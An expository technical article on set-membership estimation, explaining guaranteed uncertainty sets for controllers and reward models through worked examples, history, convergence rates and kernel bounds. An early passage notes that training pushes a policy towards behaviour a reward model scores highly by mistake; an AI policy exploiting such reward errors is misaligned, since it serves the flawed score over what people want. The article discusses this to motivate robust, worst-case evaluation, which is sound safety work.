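# Certified uncertainty bounds for learned controllers and reward models under bounded noise

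## What a guaranteed uncertainty set is

A guaranteed uncertainty set is a set of candidate models that is certain, under explicit assumptions, to include the true one. Control engineers have worked with such sets since the 1960s, mostly through a method called set-membership estimation. The engineer assumes that the error in each measurement never exceeds some known size, and keeps only the models that could have produced the data with errors that small. The result is a set of models rather than a single best guess, and the engineer designs for every model in it.

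Control engineers have made growing use of machine learning over the past decade. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) reviews this history. This growth raises the question of whether the old guarantee can cover learned components. The two that matter here are neural-network controllers and reward models, which score behaviour based on human judgements.

### Controllers, policies and reward models

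A controller is a rule that turns measurements into actions. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature and switches the heating on or off. Schoellig and colleagues define a feedback controller as a function from the current state of a system (or a measurement of it), and possibly a target to follow, to a control input. The state is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as the position and speed of a drone. In machine learning, this function is usually called a policy. In a neural network controller, the function is a neural network trained on data or in simulation.

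Designing a controller usually requires a model of the system, which is a formula for the next state given the present state and the action. Engineers estimate that formula from noisy data, so it is always somewhat wrong. Robust control therefore chooses a controller that meets the safety limits for every model in an uncertainty set, not just for the best-fitting one. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership* that if the set is too large, the controller becomes over-cautious and performs badly, and if it is so small that it leaves out the true system, the controller may be unsafe.

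A reward model is a learned function that scores behaviour, and developers train a policy to score highly on it. They need one when nobody can write a formula for what people want, such as a helpful answer or considerate driving. They collect people's judgements, often choices between two examples, and fit a function to them. The result is an estimate, like the engineer's model of a drone. Training then pushes the policy towards whatever the estimate scores highly, including behaviour that it scores highly by mistake.

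A set of reward models would offer some protection, because a developer could judge each policy by its worst reward over the set. Suppose two reward functions are both consistent with the human judgements. Policy A earns 10 under one and 2 under the other, while policy B earns 6 and 5. Policy A has the better average, but policy B has the better worst case. Policy B is certain to earn at least 5 if the true reward function is one of the two, but there is no such guarantee if the set leaves it out.

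### A worked example

The smallest useful case has one unknown number, θ (theta), and a straight line through the origin:

$$y = \theta x + \text{noise}, \qquad |\text{noise}| \le 0.5$$

The noise bound, 0.5, is the largest measurement error or disturbance that the engineer assumes will ever occur. For each of the three measurements, the gap between the measured y and the line's value θx must be 0.5 or less, which confines θ to an interval.

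| Measurement (x, y) | Condition on θ | Values of θ that remain |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2.3) | −0.5 ≤ 2.3 − θ ≤ 0.5 | 1.8 to 2.8 |
| (2, 3.8) | −0.5 ≤ 3.8 − 2θ ≤ 0.5 | 1.65 to 2.15 |
| (−1, −1.6) | −0.5 ≤ −1.6 + θ ≤ 0.5 | 1.1 to 2.1 |

The true θ has to satisfy all three conditions, so it lies where the intervals overlap, between 1.8 and 2.1. This overlap is the feasible set, which contains the models or parameter values that the data have not ruled out. The measurement at x = 1 sets its lower end, and the one at x = −1 sets its upper end. The measurement at x = 2 gives the narrowest interval, since doubling x halves the effect of the noise on the bounds for θ, but here it rules out no values that the other two allow.

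A range for θ gives a range for predictions. At x = 3 the noise-free value is 3θ, which lies between 5.4 and 6.3. A new measurement at x = 3 would have its own noise, so the engineer should expect a reading between 4.9 and 6.8.

The same range can be used to choose a safe setting. Suppose x is a machine setting and the noise-free output must not exceed 6. The engineer takes the worst θ in the set, 2.1, and keeps x at or below 6/2.1, or about 2.86. Least squares, the standard way to fit a line, estimates θ at about 1.92, which would lead the engineer to allow a setting of 3.13. If θ is really 2.1, that setting gives an output of 6.57 and breaks the limit. But the cautious setting can sacrifice output. If θ is really 1.8, it gives only 5.14 when the limit allows 6.

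Why can the true value never drop out? With T measurements and a noise bound written as w̄, the feasible set is

$$\Theta_T = \bigcap_{t=1}^{T} \{\theta : |y_t - \theta x_t| \le \bar{w}\}$$

For the true θ, y − θx is exactly the noise. The noise is within the bound by assumption, so the true θ satisfies the condition for every measurement, however many arrive. Li and colleagues use the same rule for linear dynamic systems, where y is the next state, x is the present state and control input stacked together, and θ is a matrix. They stress that the argument needs no statistics. The noise need not average zero or be independent over time, and an opponent could even choose the most misleading errors within the bound. Statistical assumptions are needed to work out how fast the feasible set shrinks towards the true θ.

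An uncertainty set is valid if it contains the true model. The feasible set is valid if the noise bound is correct and the truth really is a line through the origin. An engineer who understates the noise may lose this guarantee without finding out. If the true θ is 1.85, the three errors in the example were 0.45, 0.1 and 0.25 in size. An assumed bound of 0.4 would have given a feasible set from 1.9 to 2.0, which is narrow but excludes the true value. A bound of 0.3 would have exposed the mistake by leaving no feasible values, because the measurement at x = 1 would require θ to be at least 2.0 and the one at x = −1 would require it to be at most 1.9. Overstating the noise keeps the set valid but makes it less precise. A bound of 1 would have given a set from 1.4 to 2.4, more than three times as wide as the original.

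The shape of the model is also an assumption. All three measurements have x between −1 and 2, so the prediction at x = 3 assumes that the line continues past the data. If the real relationship bends after x = 2, the interval from 5.4 to 6.3 is no longer guaranteed to contain the true value. This is a case of distribution shift, where the model is used under different conditions from those in which the data were gathered. Distribution shift can also happen while x stays between −1 and 2, for instance if the machine wears and θ drifts to 2.3.

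### Three meanings of "certified"

Researchers apply the word "certified" to at least three different claims, and it is easy to read one of them as another.

The interval from 1.8 to 2.1 is certain to contain θ if the noise stays within 0.5 and the relationship is a line through the origin. This guarantee has no confidence percentage attached. If either assumption fails, the argument no longer supports any bound on θ, even a weaker one.

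A claim can instead hold with a stated probability. Suppose the noise in the example follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.25. Then about one error in 22 is larger than 0.5, and no finite noise bound is strictly correct. The standard calculation gives a 95% interval for θ from about 1.72 to 2.12. The 95% describes the procedure. If the engineer repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain θ, but the engineer couldn't tell which ones missed it.

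Set-membership estimation can give a probabilistic guarantee instead of an absolute one. *Beyond Bounded Noise* (Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a procedure that does not assume bounded noise. It assumes sub-Gaussian noise, which can be of any size so long as large values are at least as rare as under some normal distribution. From a finite number of measurements, the procedure constructs a set that contains the true parameters with high probability, and it works for a wide class of nonlinear systems. The stability and performance guarantees of a controller designed from this set are therefore also probabilistic. Schoellig and colleagues make the same distinction in their overview of the field, where engineers represent the error of a learned model either as a bounded disturbance or as a probability distribution. They also note that model-free reinforcement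 learning, which trains a policy by trial and error without a model of the system, has no built-in guarantee for the system under control.

The word can also mean that a function is robust to perturbations up to a size someone chose. For example, if a faulty sensor shifts x by up to 0.1, the output of the fitted line with slope 1.92 changes by at most 0.192. Proving a result of this type for a neural network can take a lot of work. The proof concerns only the fitted function, so it holds even if the function fits the data badly. A drone whose controller is certified against sensor errors of up to 0.1 can still crash when a sensor is off by 0.2, or when the drone doesn't respond to its motors as the designers' model predicted.

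Set-membership estimation is meant to produce claims that are certain given its assumptions. These claims are about the world as well as a fitted function, which makes them more ambitious than a perturbation certificate, but they are guaranteed only if the assumptions are true of the world.

### Origins

The method grew out of the problem of tracking a moving object through noisy observations. The most common approach treated disturbances and measurement errors as random, with known statistics. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) credit Witsenhausen with being the first to assume only that the uncertain quantities belong to given sets, in an MIT report of May 1966.

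Two 1968 papers developed the idea. Schweppe (1968), in *Recursive state estimation*, had in mind tracking an evasive target. The method suits this problem because a pilot trying to escape has no reason to follow a probability distribution but cannot exceed the aircraft's limits. Schweppe's estimate of the target's state is a set. The smallest such set was usually impractical to compute, so his algorithm updates an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) that always contains the true state. He described the algorithm as "still unproven" because its performance had not yet been evaluated. Later that year, Witsenhausen (1968), in *Sets of possible states of linear systems given perturbed observations*, showed how to update the exact set of possible states with each new observation. He noted that this set serves the same purpose as the posterior distribution (the updated probabilities after seeing the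 data) in the random case.

Schweppe's ellipsoid is valid because it encloses the feasible set, even though it is larger. The same principle applies well beyond tracking, so an engineer can give up some precision to make computation easier and still keep the guarantee. Bertsekas and Rhodes worked out when this is necessary. If the limit applies to the total energy of the disturbances over the whole period, the set of possible states is exactly an ellipsoid, and its centre follows the same equations as the Kalman filter, the standard estimator for random noise. If the limit applies separately at each instant, which they considered far more natural in practice, the set is generally not an ellipsoid and no finite list of numbers describes it. They enclosed it in an ellipsoid instead, but wrote that how closely the ellipsoid fits was "a very difficult question to answer in general".

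Bertsekas (1971) applied this description of uncertainty to control in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Control of uncertain systems with a set-membership description of the uncertainty*. In 1982, Fogel and Huang applied the bounded-noise approach to system identification, where the unknowns are the model's parameters, as in the example with θ. This version bears most directly on learned models. By the time Milanese and Vicino (1991) surveyed the subject in *Optimal Estimation theory for dynamic systems with set membership uncertainty*, it was also called "unknown but bounded" error. Combettes (1993), in *The foundations of set theoretic estimation*, gave the general form, in which each piece of information, whether a measurement or prior knowledge, corresponds to a set of acceptable solutions, and the answer is the intersection of those sets.

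### The competing views

Researchers disagree about what these guarantees should assume and what they should promise. Those who take a worst-case view keep every possibility that the data and the noise bound allow. Some of them start from a formula with unknown parameters, while others assume only a limit on how fast the unknown function can change. Researchers who take a probabilistic view accept a small, stated chance of error to avoid assuming a hard limit on the noise. One of their methods is conformal prediction, which sets the width of a prediction interval from past errors. Sceptics accept the mathematics but doubt the assumptions. They argue that physics may limit a gust of wind, but nothing comparable limits the error in a person's judgement, and that a newly trained policy may bring about situations unlike any in the data behind its certificate.

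## The worst-case view: keep every parameter the data allow

Supporters of set-membership estimation work on systems with limits that must not be crossed, such as drones and building heating systems. Disturbances like wind gusts and heat exchange with the outside air can push these systems towards their limits. Li and colleagues argue that such disturbances are bounded in practice, and point out that researchers who study control under hard safety limits usually assume so. If gusts could be any size, no controller could guarantee that a drone stays within its limits. An engineer who wants this guarantee therefore needs a noise bound anyway, and set-membership estimation uses the same bound to learn the model.

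The usual alternative is to fit the model by least squares and draw a confidence region around the estimate. Li and colleagues object that these regions come from general probability inequalities whose constants can be much larger than necessary. Larger constants give a larger region and a more cautious controller. The feasible set is not enlarged in this way, because it contains exactly the models that the data and the noise bound allow.

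### The feasible set for a linear system

In a linear dynamic system, the next state depends on the present state, the control input and a disturbance:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t$$

The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes the effect of the input. Both are unknown. As in the straight-line example, θ stands for everything unknown, here the pair (A, B). With the state and input stacked into one vector, z, the next state is θz + w. If 𝒲 is the set of disturbances that the noise bound allows, the feasible set after T steps is

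$$\Theta_T = \{\theta : x_{t+1} - \theta z_t \in \mathcal{W} \ \text{ at each step } t = 0, 1, \dots, T-1\}$$

The earlier proof of validity carries over, and for the true parameters, θ*, it takes one line:

$$x_{t+1} - \theta^* z_t = w_t \in \mathcal{W} \ \text{ for every } t, \quad \text{so} \quad \theta^* \in \Theta_T$$

The worst-case view requires only that the disturbance stay within its bound. Suppose x is always 1 in the straight-line example, the noise bound is 0.5, and a steady wind adds exactly 0.3 to every reading. Least squares settles on θ + 0.3. Because the readings are identical, the standard confidence interval has zero width and excludes θ. The feasible set runs from θ − 0.2 to θ + 0.8, so it contains the true value. More data won't narrow this set, but it still shows the engineer which values the data and the noise bound allow.

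Independence is also a strong assumption in a dynamic system, because each state depends on earlier disturbances. This dependence complicates any statistical analysis but doesn't affect the one-line proof.

### How a controller uses the set

Model predictive control is a common way to keep a system within its limits. At each step, the controller measures the state, plans a short sequence of inputs and applies only the first. In the robust version, the plan must keep the system within its limits for every parameter in the uncertainty set and every disturbance within the bound. The robust adaptive version also updates the uncertainty set as data arrive.

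Li and colleagues simulate a case with one state and one input. Initially, A is known to be between 1 and 1.2, B is known to be between 0.9 and 1.1, and disturbances never exceed 0.1 in size. The state must stay between −10 and 10. Suppose the state is 8 and the planned input is −1 for three steps. The state could be from 6.8 to 8.8 after the first step and from 5.6 to 9.76 after the second. After the third, the upper end of the range is about 10.9, so the controller must reject the plan. If the true values, A = 1.2 and B = 0.9, had already been identified from the data, the first range would have been only 8.6 to 8.8, because only the disturbance would still be uncertain.

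Control engineers call such a sequence of ranges a state tube. *Active exploration in adaptive model predictive control* (Parsi, Iannelli and Smith, 2020) describes a full algorithm built on one. Each cross-section of the tube must contain every state that could follow from the previous cross-section, and the whole tube must stay within the limits. To stop the tube from widening at every step, the input u = Kx + v includes a feedback term Kx. The engineer fixes K in advance, and the controller chooses v. Li and colleagues set K to −1 in their example, so each step multiplies the state by A − B, which is between −0.1 and 0.3 for every parameter in the initial set. Any spread in the state then shrinks at each step, apart from what the unknown B and the new disturbance add. The tube must also end in a region where the feedback alone can keep the system within its limits from then on.

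After each measurement, the controller discards the parameters that the new data rule out. The updated set always lies inside the old one, so a plan that respected the limits for every parameter in the old set also respects them for every parameter in the new one. Other, less cautious plans also become available. When Li and colleagues made their controller follow a moving target, its performance soon matched that of a controller that knew the true parameters. It took longer to do so when it used a 90% least-squares confidence region instead. They also show that for another robust design, the performance gap from the best possible controller eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

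### When the set shrinks

The one-line proof guarantees that the feasible set is valid, but not that it becomes small. For that, the data have to vary enough in every direction to identify every parameter, a condition known as persistent excitation. Li and colleagues define it through windows of m consecutive steps:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=t_0}^{t_0+m-1} z_t z_t^\top \succeq \alpha^2 I$$

In words, the average squared size of z along every direction must be at least α² in every window, for some fixed α above zero. A controller that works well can still violate this condition. If the input is always exactly −x, the data reveal only the difference A − B. The pair A = 1.2 and B = 0.9 then gives the same predictions as A = 1.1 and B = 0.8, so no amount of such data can distinguish them.

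The simplest remedy is to add a small random term to the input. Li and colleagues used one of at most 0.01 in their tracking example, where the input could be as large as 10. Parsi and colleagues' controller instead predicts how the next measurement would shrink the set of possible parameters, and favours inputs that would remove the parameters that hurt performance most. The prediction rests on a point estimate that could be wrong, so the controller uses it only to compare expected performance and still checks the safety limits against the full set. This makes the optimisation problem harder at every step. Parsi and colleagues also warn that a fixed requirement of persistent excitation can make a controller keep disturbing the system after it has enough information.

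The noise has to vary as well as the inputs. Suppose again that x is always 1 and the noise bound is 0.5. If the noise is zero every time, each reading equals θ and the feasible set stays at θ ± 0.5. Readings after the first add no information, because the assumed bound still allows for errors that never occur. But a reading with noise of +0.5 rules out every value below θ, and one with noise of −0.5 rules out every value above it.

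This is why the convergence results assume random noise and a tight bound, one that the noise comes arbitrarily close to with positive probability. If the true limit is 0.5 and the engineer assumes 0.6, the width in this example never falls below 0.2. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for linear systems, where the remaining uncertainty is proportional to how far the assumed bound exceeds the true one. They also give a method for learning the bound from data.

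### How fast the set shrinks

When x is fixed at 1 and the noise is uniformly distributed between −0.5 and 0.5, we can calculate exactly how fast the feasible set shrinks. The largest reading determines the set's lower end and the smallest reading determines its upper end, so the width is 1 minus the gap between the largest and smallest noise values. For T independent draws, this gap averages (T − 1)/(T + 1), so the expected width is 2/(T + 1).

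| Measurements | Expected width of the feasible set | Width of a 95% least-squares interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| 99 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 999 | 0.002 | 0.036 |

Least squares averages the data, so its error falls in proportion to 1/√T, and four times as much data halves it. The width of the feasible set depends on how close the most extreme noise values come to the noise bound. That gap falls in proportion to 1/T, so four times as much data cuts the width to about a quarter. The feasible set is narrower and certain to contain θ, while the least-squares interval misses it about 5% of the time.

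The advantage disappears if the noise rarely approaches its limits. Suppose the bound is still 0.5 but the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, cut off at ±0.5. The largest of 99 draws is typically about 0.25, which leaves a feasible set about 0.5 wide, while the least-squares interval is about 0.04 wide. The bound is technically tight because noise near 0.5 is possible, but the engineer would need a very large number of samples to see any.

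Li and colleagues proved what they believe is the first rate of this kind for dynamic systems. Their theorem bounds the probability that the diameter of the feasible set, the largest distance between any two of its members, exceeds a chosen value. The bound is the sum of two terms. The first accounts for the chance that the data varied too little in some window of m steps, and the second for the chance that the noise did not come close enough to its limits at the right moments.

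The second term comes from tracking one wrong candidate. If a candidate differs from the true parameters by γ, its apparent error at each step is w − γz, and it remains only if this error stays within the bound. When γz is large, that requires the noise to stay well away from one of its limits. Persistent excitation ensures that γz is large at least once in each window of m steps. The noise at that step is independent of the past, so with some probability q it falls close enough to the limit to rule out the candidate. The probability that the candidate remains after all T/m windows is therefore at most (1 − q)^(T/m). For uniformly distributed noise, q is proportional to the size of γ, so candidates with errors much larger than m/T are almost certainly ruled out. The window length m only needs to grow with the logarithm of T.

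For a system with n_x states and n_u inputs, the full result compares with least squares as follows. Both expressions omit constants, and the first also omits logarithms.

$$\text{feasible set: } \frac{n_x^{1.5}(n_x+n_u)^2}{T} \qquad\qquad \text{least squares: } \frac{\sqrt{n_x+n_u}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

The first expression improves faster with data but gets worse much faster with the size of the system. The proof has to cover every direction in which a candidate could be wrong, and the number it must check grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. For a system with four states and two inputs, the numerator is 288 in the first expression and about 2.4 in the second. If the omitted constants were equal, the feasible set's bound would take about 14,000 steps to become as small as the other.

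The simulations suggest that the theorem overstates the effect of system size. Li and colleagues tested a linear model of a Boeing 747 in flight, which has four states, two inputs and 24 unknown parameters. Over ten random runs for each type of noise, the feasible set was smaller than the 90% least-squares region and shrank faster. They then ran systems with 5 to 25 states for 1,000 steps each. Increasing the size did not worsen the results for the feasible set much more than for least squares, so they conclude that the steep dependence on size in the theorem is probably an artefact of the proof.

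Two features of these tests favour the feasible set. First, Li and colleagues computed the least-squares regions with a kind of formula they consider loose, although they used the smaller of two published versions. Second, the noise came close to its limits fairly often. In the Boeing test it was either uniform or normal with a cut-off at two standard deviations, and even in the normal case about one draw in 36 fell within 10% of the limit.

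The theorem assumes that every component of the disturbance has the same limit, but in a power grid, for example, some sites have much more solar or wind capacity than others. Xu and Li (2024) point out in *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Set Membership Estimation for Linear Systems* that if an engineer handles this by drawing a larger box around the true noise set, the bound is no longer tight and the feasible set may stop shrinking. They extend the analysis to noise sets of any convex shape, meaning one without dents or holes.

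Under the classical assumption, where the noise must come close to every point on the boundary, their rate for common distributions is T^(−1/n_x). With four states, halving the width takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for least squares. Xu and Li say that this rate does not explain how well the method performs in simulations, and they propose a weaker assumption under which the noise only has to enter thin slices along parts of the boundary. For example, if noise is uniform in a four-dimensional box, the chance of landing within a small distance ε of a given corner is proportional to ε⁴, but for a given face it is proportional to ε. The weaker assumption leads to faster rates in some cases.

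### Nonlinear systems that are linear in their parameters

Few real systems are linear, but set-membership estimation doesn't need the state to enter the equation in a straight line. It is enough for the unknown parameters to do so. Musavi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems*, study systems of the form

$$x_{t+1} = \Theta_* \, \phi(x_t, u_t) + w_t$$

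where the engineer knows the functions in φ and has to learn the matrix Θ*. For a pendulum, φ includes the sine of the angle, and the unknown numbers depend on the mass and the length of the rod. For a drone with 13 state variables, there are seven unknowns, which depend on its mass and on how that mass is distributed. The feasible set has the same definition as before, with φ in place of z, and the one-line proof still holds.

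The harder problem is persistent excitation. In a linear system, random inputs usually provide it. In a nonlinear system, they may never take the state to the places where a parameter has any effect. Musavi and colleagues give an example in which the next state is

$$x_{t+1} = a f(x_t - 4) + b u_t + w_t$$

and the function f is zero for negative values and rises very smoothly above zero. The input never exceeds 2 and the noise never exceeds 1. Starting from zero, the state can never get past 3, so f is always zero and the data contain no information about a. The feasible set stays as wide in that direction as the engineer's initial guess. It is still valid, but a controller that later takes the state beyond 4 would have learned nothing about what happens there.

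Musavi and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the functions in φ are real-analytic, meaning that each equals a convergent power series near every point. Polynomials, sines and exponentials all qualify. A real-analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of negligible size, so random noise keeps moving the state away from the places where the function vanishes. However, the noise must not be purely discrete, because noise that only ever moved an angle to π or −π would make the sine zero each time.

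If the system is stable and the noise bound is tight, then the feasible set shrinks at the same 1/T rate as in the linear case for noise such as uniform or truncated normal, while the least-squares error falls as 1/√T. Both methods followed these rates in simulations of the pendulum and the drone. The proof shows that the constants in the rates exist but gives no formula for them, so an engineer cannot use it to predict how much data to collect. This matters less for set-membership estimation, because the engineer can compute the width of the feasible set from the data at any time and stop when it is small enough.

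### Fixing the accuracy before the experiment

All of these rates assume random noise. Someone who takes the worst-case view because they distrust statistical assumptions would want to know how small the feasible set will be even with the least favorable noise within the bound. In the straight-line example, this depends on the input. When the noise bound is 0.5, a single measurement at x leaves a feasible set of width 1/|x|. An input of 50 therefore guarantees a width of 0.02 for any noise within the bound, the same width that 99 measurements at x = 1 give on average with uniform noise. The engineer can guarantee a smaller set by using larger inputs, if the machine can tolerate them.

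Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel (2026) take this approach to linear dynamic systems in *Experiment Design for Set-membership Identification*. They measure the feasible set by its radius, the largest error that the best single estimate within the set could have. They aim to fix the whole input sequence before the experiment starts and guarantee that the radius ends up below a chosen tolerance, for every system that fits the engineer's prior knowledge and every disturbance sequence within the bound. They call such inputs universal and give several ways to design them.

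Prior knowledge can reduce the data required. Without noise, the standard recipe uses persistently exciting inputs of a certain order, which takes at least nm + n + m steps for n states and m inputs, or 14 steps for a system the size of the Boeing model. In an example from Shakouri and colleagues with one state and two inputs, the standard recipe needs five steps, but four are enough if the engineer knows that a certain combination of the parameters is not zero. They also report designs for noisy data that need fewer measurements than existing methods based on persistent excitation.

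Shakouri and colleagues prove that no input sequence can guarantee exact identification from noisy data unless the possible systems are separated by some minimum distance. Otherwise there are always two systems so similar that noise within the bound could hide the difference. For parameters that can take any value in a range, such as mass or length, a worst-case guarantee therefore always leaves some uncertainty about the true value.

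### The cost of an exact set

The feasible set is a polytope, a shape with flat faces, when the noise set is a box. Each new measurement adds two inequalities for every state variable, and each inequality can add a face. In the Boeing model, that is eight inequalities per step, or 8,000 after 1,000 steps. Many are redundant, but identifying them takes computation. Li and colleagues note that linear programming, which is standard and efficient, can handle the exact set, but the size of the problem grows in proportion to the amount of data. A controller that has to choose an input every hundredth of a second would eventually not have enough time to solve it.

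Engineers therefore enclose the polytope in a simpler shape, as Schweppe did with his ellipsoid. The guarantee still holds, but the controller now has to allow for parameters that the data have ruled out. Suppose the data imply that two parameters differ by at most 0.1 and that their sum is between −1 and 1. The feasible set is a thin diagonal strip. The smallest upright box around it has about six times its area and allows the parameters to differ by as much as 1.1. The smallest ellipse adds only 57% to the area, because it can tilt to follow the strip. But ellipsoids can add proportionally more volume as the number of parameters grows. In six dimensions, the smallest ellipsoid around a box has about 17 times the volume of the box.

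Parsi and colleagues compromise by using a polytope whose faces have fixed directions. After each measurement, one linear program per face calculates how far that face can move inwards without cutting off any parameter that both the old set and the recent data allow. The number of faces never changes, so the work at each step stays roughly constant. The engineer can choose more faces for a closer fit or fewer for speed.

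Musavi and colleagues tested such a compromise on the pendulum. They recorded how many measurements and how much computing time each method needed to reach a precision of 0.0001, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Measurements | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares with random inputs | 160,000 | 11.7 |
| Least squares with inputs chosen to explore | 41,000 | 20.1 |
| Feasible set in an enclosure with fixed faces | 4,500 | 17.2 |
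| Exact feasible set | 3,500 | 187.2 |

The exact set needed about a forty-fifth of the data that ordinary least squares did, but took 16 times as long. The enclosure kept almost all of the saving in data and cut the time by a factor of 11. The comparison also held the feasible sets to a stricter standard, since they had to be narrower than the threshold in every parameter, while least squares only needed its actual error to fall below the threshold and stay there. An engineer with a real pendulum couldn't observe that error and would have to rely on a wider confidence interval. On the other hand, the accompanying plots used noise cut off at one standard deviation, which was often near its limits.

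The set of possible parameters for a pendulum with two unknowns is also easy to enclose. The 1/T theorems apply to the exact set, not to the enclosures that most real-time controllers would use. Li and colleagues, and later Musavi and colleagues, list the convergence rate of these faster enclosure methods as an open problem.

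## The worst-case view without a parametric model: bounds on the unknown function

The engineers who tested the pendulum knew its equation except for two numbers. Many other systems have no known equation. An engineer could choose a flexible formula, such as a polynomial, and treat its coefficients as the unknown parameters, but the one-line proof of validity only works if the true function has that form. Milanese and Novara (2004), in *Set Membership identification of nonlinear systems*, point out that searching for a suitable formula can take a long time and still produces an approximation, whose effect on the model's error is hard to evaluate.

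The alternative keeps the noise bound but replaces the formula with a limit on how fast the function can change. The feasible set then contains functions instead of parameter values. It includes every function that respects the limit and passes within the noise bound of every measurement.

### Bounds from a limit on slope

The limit is a Lipschitz constant, g. If the input moves by a distance d, the output changes by at most gd. Suppose a measurement at x_k gave the reading y_k, with noise of at most e. The true value at x_k is then at most y_k + e, so the true value at any other input x is at most y_k + e + g|x − x_k|. Every measurement gives a ceiling of this kind, and the lowest one is the upper bound. The highest of the corresponding floors is the lower bound:

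$$\max_k \big(y_k - e - g|x - x_k|\big) \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; \min_k \big(y_k + e + g|x - x_k|\big)$$

Suppose the measurements are (0, 1.0) and (1, 1.4), the noise bound is e = 0.1, and the Lipschitz constant is g = 1. At x = 0.5, the first measurement gives a ceiling of 1.0 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1.6 and the second gives 2.0, so the upper bound is 1.6. The floors are 0.4 and 0.8, so the lower bound is 0.8. At x = 3, the nearer measurement is two units away, and the interval runs from −0.7 to 3.5.

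Milanese and Novara prove that no tighter bounds follow from the same assumptions, because the ceiling is itself a possible true function. Its slope never exceeds 1, and it passes through 1.1 at x = 0 and 1.5 at x = 1, both within 0.1 of the readings. A lower ceiling could therefore exclude the true function. The proof assumes a smooth function and the ceiling has corners, but smooth functions can come as close to it as we like. They also prove that the midpoint of the interval is the estimate with the smallest worst-case error. The midpoint is 1.2 at x = 0.5, where it can be wrong by at most 0.4, and 1.4 at x = 3, where it can be wrong by up to 2.1.

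An engineer who knew that the function was a straight line could compute much tighter bounds from the same two measurements. The line would have to lie between 1.1 and 1.3 at x = 0.5, and between 1.7 and 2.7 at x = 3. Without that knowledge, both intervals are about four times as wide.

Without a parametric model, the engineer also needs more data, which is a serious obstacle for any controller with many inputs. In a parametric model, measurements from one region determine parameters that apply everywhere. With only a Lipschitz constant, a measurement is informative only near where it was taken, because the interval can widen by 2g for every unit of distance from the nearest measurement. With one input between 0 and 1, ten evenly spaced measurements leave no point more than 0.05 from a measurement. With six such inputs, as in the Boeing model with its four states and two controls, the same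 coverage would take more than 12 million measurements.

The calculation takes little computation. Milanese and Novara note in *Set Membership Estimation of Nonlinear Regressions*, an earlier conference paper, that the work grows only in proportion to the number of measurements times the number of inputs. They also allow for errors in x, which matter in a dynamic system because x usually includes earlier noisy readings. If x may be wrong by up to δ, the engineer replaces e with e + gδ. In the example, an input error of up to 0.05 would widen the interval at x = 0.5 to between 0.75 and 1.65.

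### Checking the assumptions against the data

As with the straight line earlier, setting e or g too low can leave the feasible set empty. In the two-point example, the true value is at most 1.1 at x = 0 and at least 1.3 at x = 1, so the data rule out any g below 0.2. If e were 0.2 instead of 0.1, a constant function would fit, and the data would not rule out any value of g. Milanese and Novara generalize this test by computing, for each candidate noise bound, the smallest Lipschitz constant that the data allow. The engineer then has to choose a value above it.

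Passing the test doesn't show that the assumptions are true. If the function has a narrow spike between two measurements, the data look smooth and a low value of g passes. Milanese and Novara say that later data may refute assumptions that the present data support. How an engineer could know g in advance is a separate problem.

The method was tested on a water heater, using 3,000 readings of temperature and voltage taken three seconds apart. The models were built from the first 2,000 readings and used to simulate the last 1,000. The midpoint estimate had a typical error of 0.96°C, compared with 0.80°C for a small neural network and 0.70°C when the bounds were applied to the network's remaining error.

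These figures show that the midpoint is a reasonable estimate, but not that the intervals contained the true values. The noise bound was also partly tuned for accuracy, so the actual noise may have exceeded it. The temperature sensor was accurate to 0.5°C, and Milanese and Novara added 3% of the temperature because that value gave the lowest simulation error among those the data allowed. This made the assumed bound 1.7°C at 40°C.

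### Limiting complexity instead of slope

A Lipschitz constant allows the function to zigzag between measurements at its maximum slope. Many physical systems respond more smoothly, and assuming this smoothness can give narrower intervals.

The usual tool is a kernel, a formula k(x, x′) for how closely the outputs at two inputs are related. A common choice is exp(−(x − x′)²), which equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards zero as they move apart. For a fixed x′, the graph of this formula is a smooth bump centred on x′. The kernel's function space, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, contains every weighted sum of such bumps and the limits of infinite sums.

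Each function in the space has a norm, which measures its complexity. For a sum of bumps with centres x_i and weights a_i,

$$\|f\|^2 = \sum_i \sum_j a_i a_j\, k(x_i, x_j)$$

The norm is large if the function takes large values or changes sharply over short distances. With the kernel above, a function that equals 1 at both x = 0 and x = 0.5 can have a norm as low as 1.06. A function that drops from 1 to −1 between the same two points must have a norm of at least 3.01.

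The engineer assumes that the norm of the true function is at most some number Γ (gamma), which takes the place of g. The upper bound at x is then the answer to a worst-case optimisation problem:

$$\text{maximise } f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |y_k - f(x_k)| \le e \ \text{ for every } k, \qquad \|f\| \le \Gamma$$

Minimising f(x) under the same conditions gives the lower bound. The search covers infinitely many functions, but there is always a worst-case function that is a weighted sum of one bump at each measurement and one at x, so only the weights are unknown. The problem is also convex, so a solver cannot get stuck at a false optimum.

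With only two measurements, we can solve it by hand. The table compares the results for Γ = 2 with the earlier intervals.

| Assumption about the function | Interval at x = 0.5 | Interval at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| It is a straight line | 1.1 to 1.3 | 1.7 to 2.7 |
| Its slope is at most 1 | 0.8 to 1.6 | −0.7 to 3.5 |
| Its slope is at most 2.83 | −0.11 to 2.51 | −4.36 to 7.16 |
| Its kernel norm is at most 2 | 0.76 to 1.88 | −1.43 to 1.47 |

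A norm of 2 allows slopes of up to 2.83 with this kernel, so the fair comparison is between the last two rows. The kernel interval is less than half as wide as the slope-based one at x = 0.5, and about a quarter as wide at x = 3, because a function that zigzagged at full slope would exceed the norm limit. Farther out, the slope-based interval keeps growing, while the kernel interval levels off at about ±1.45, but only because the engineer has assumed a limit on the function's size everywhere, including where there are no data.

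At x = 3, the intervals for the straight line and the kernel do not overlap. Each is certain to contain the true value if its own assumption holds, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. The data do not show which, because both assumptions fit the two measurements.

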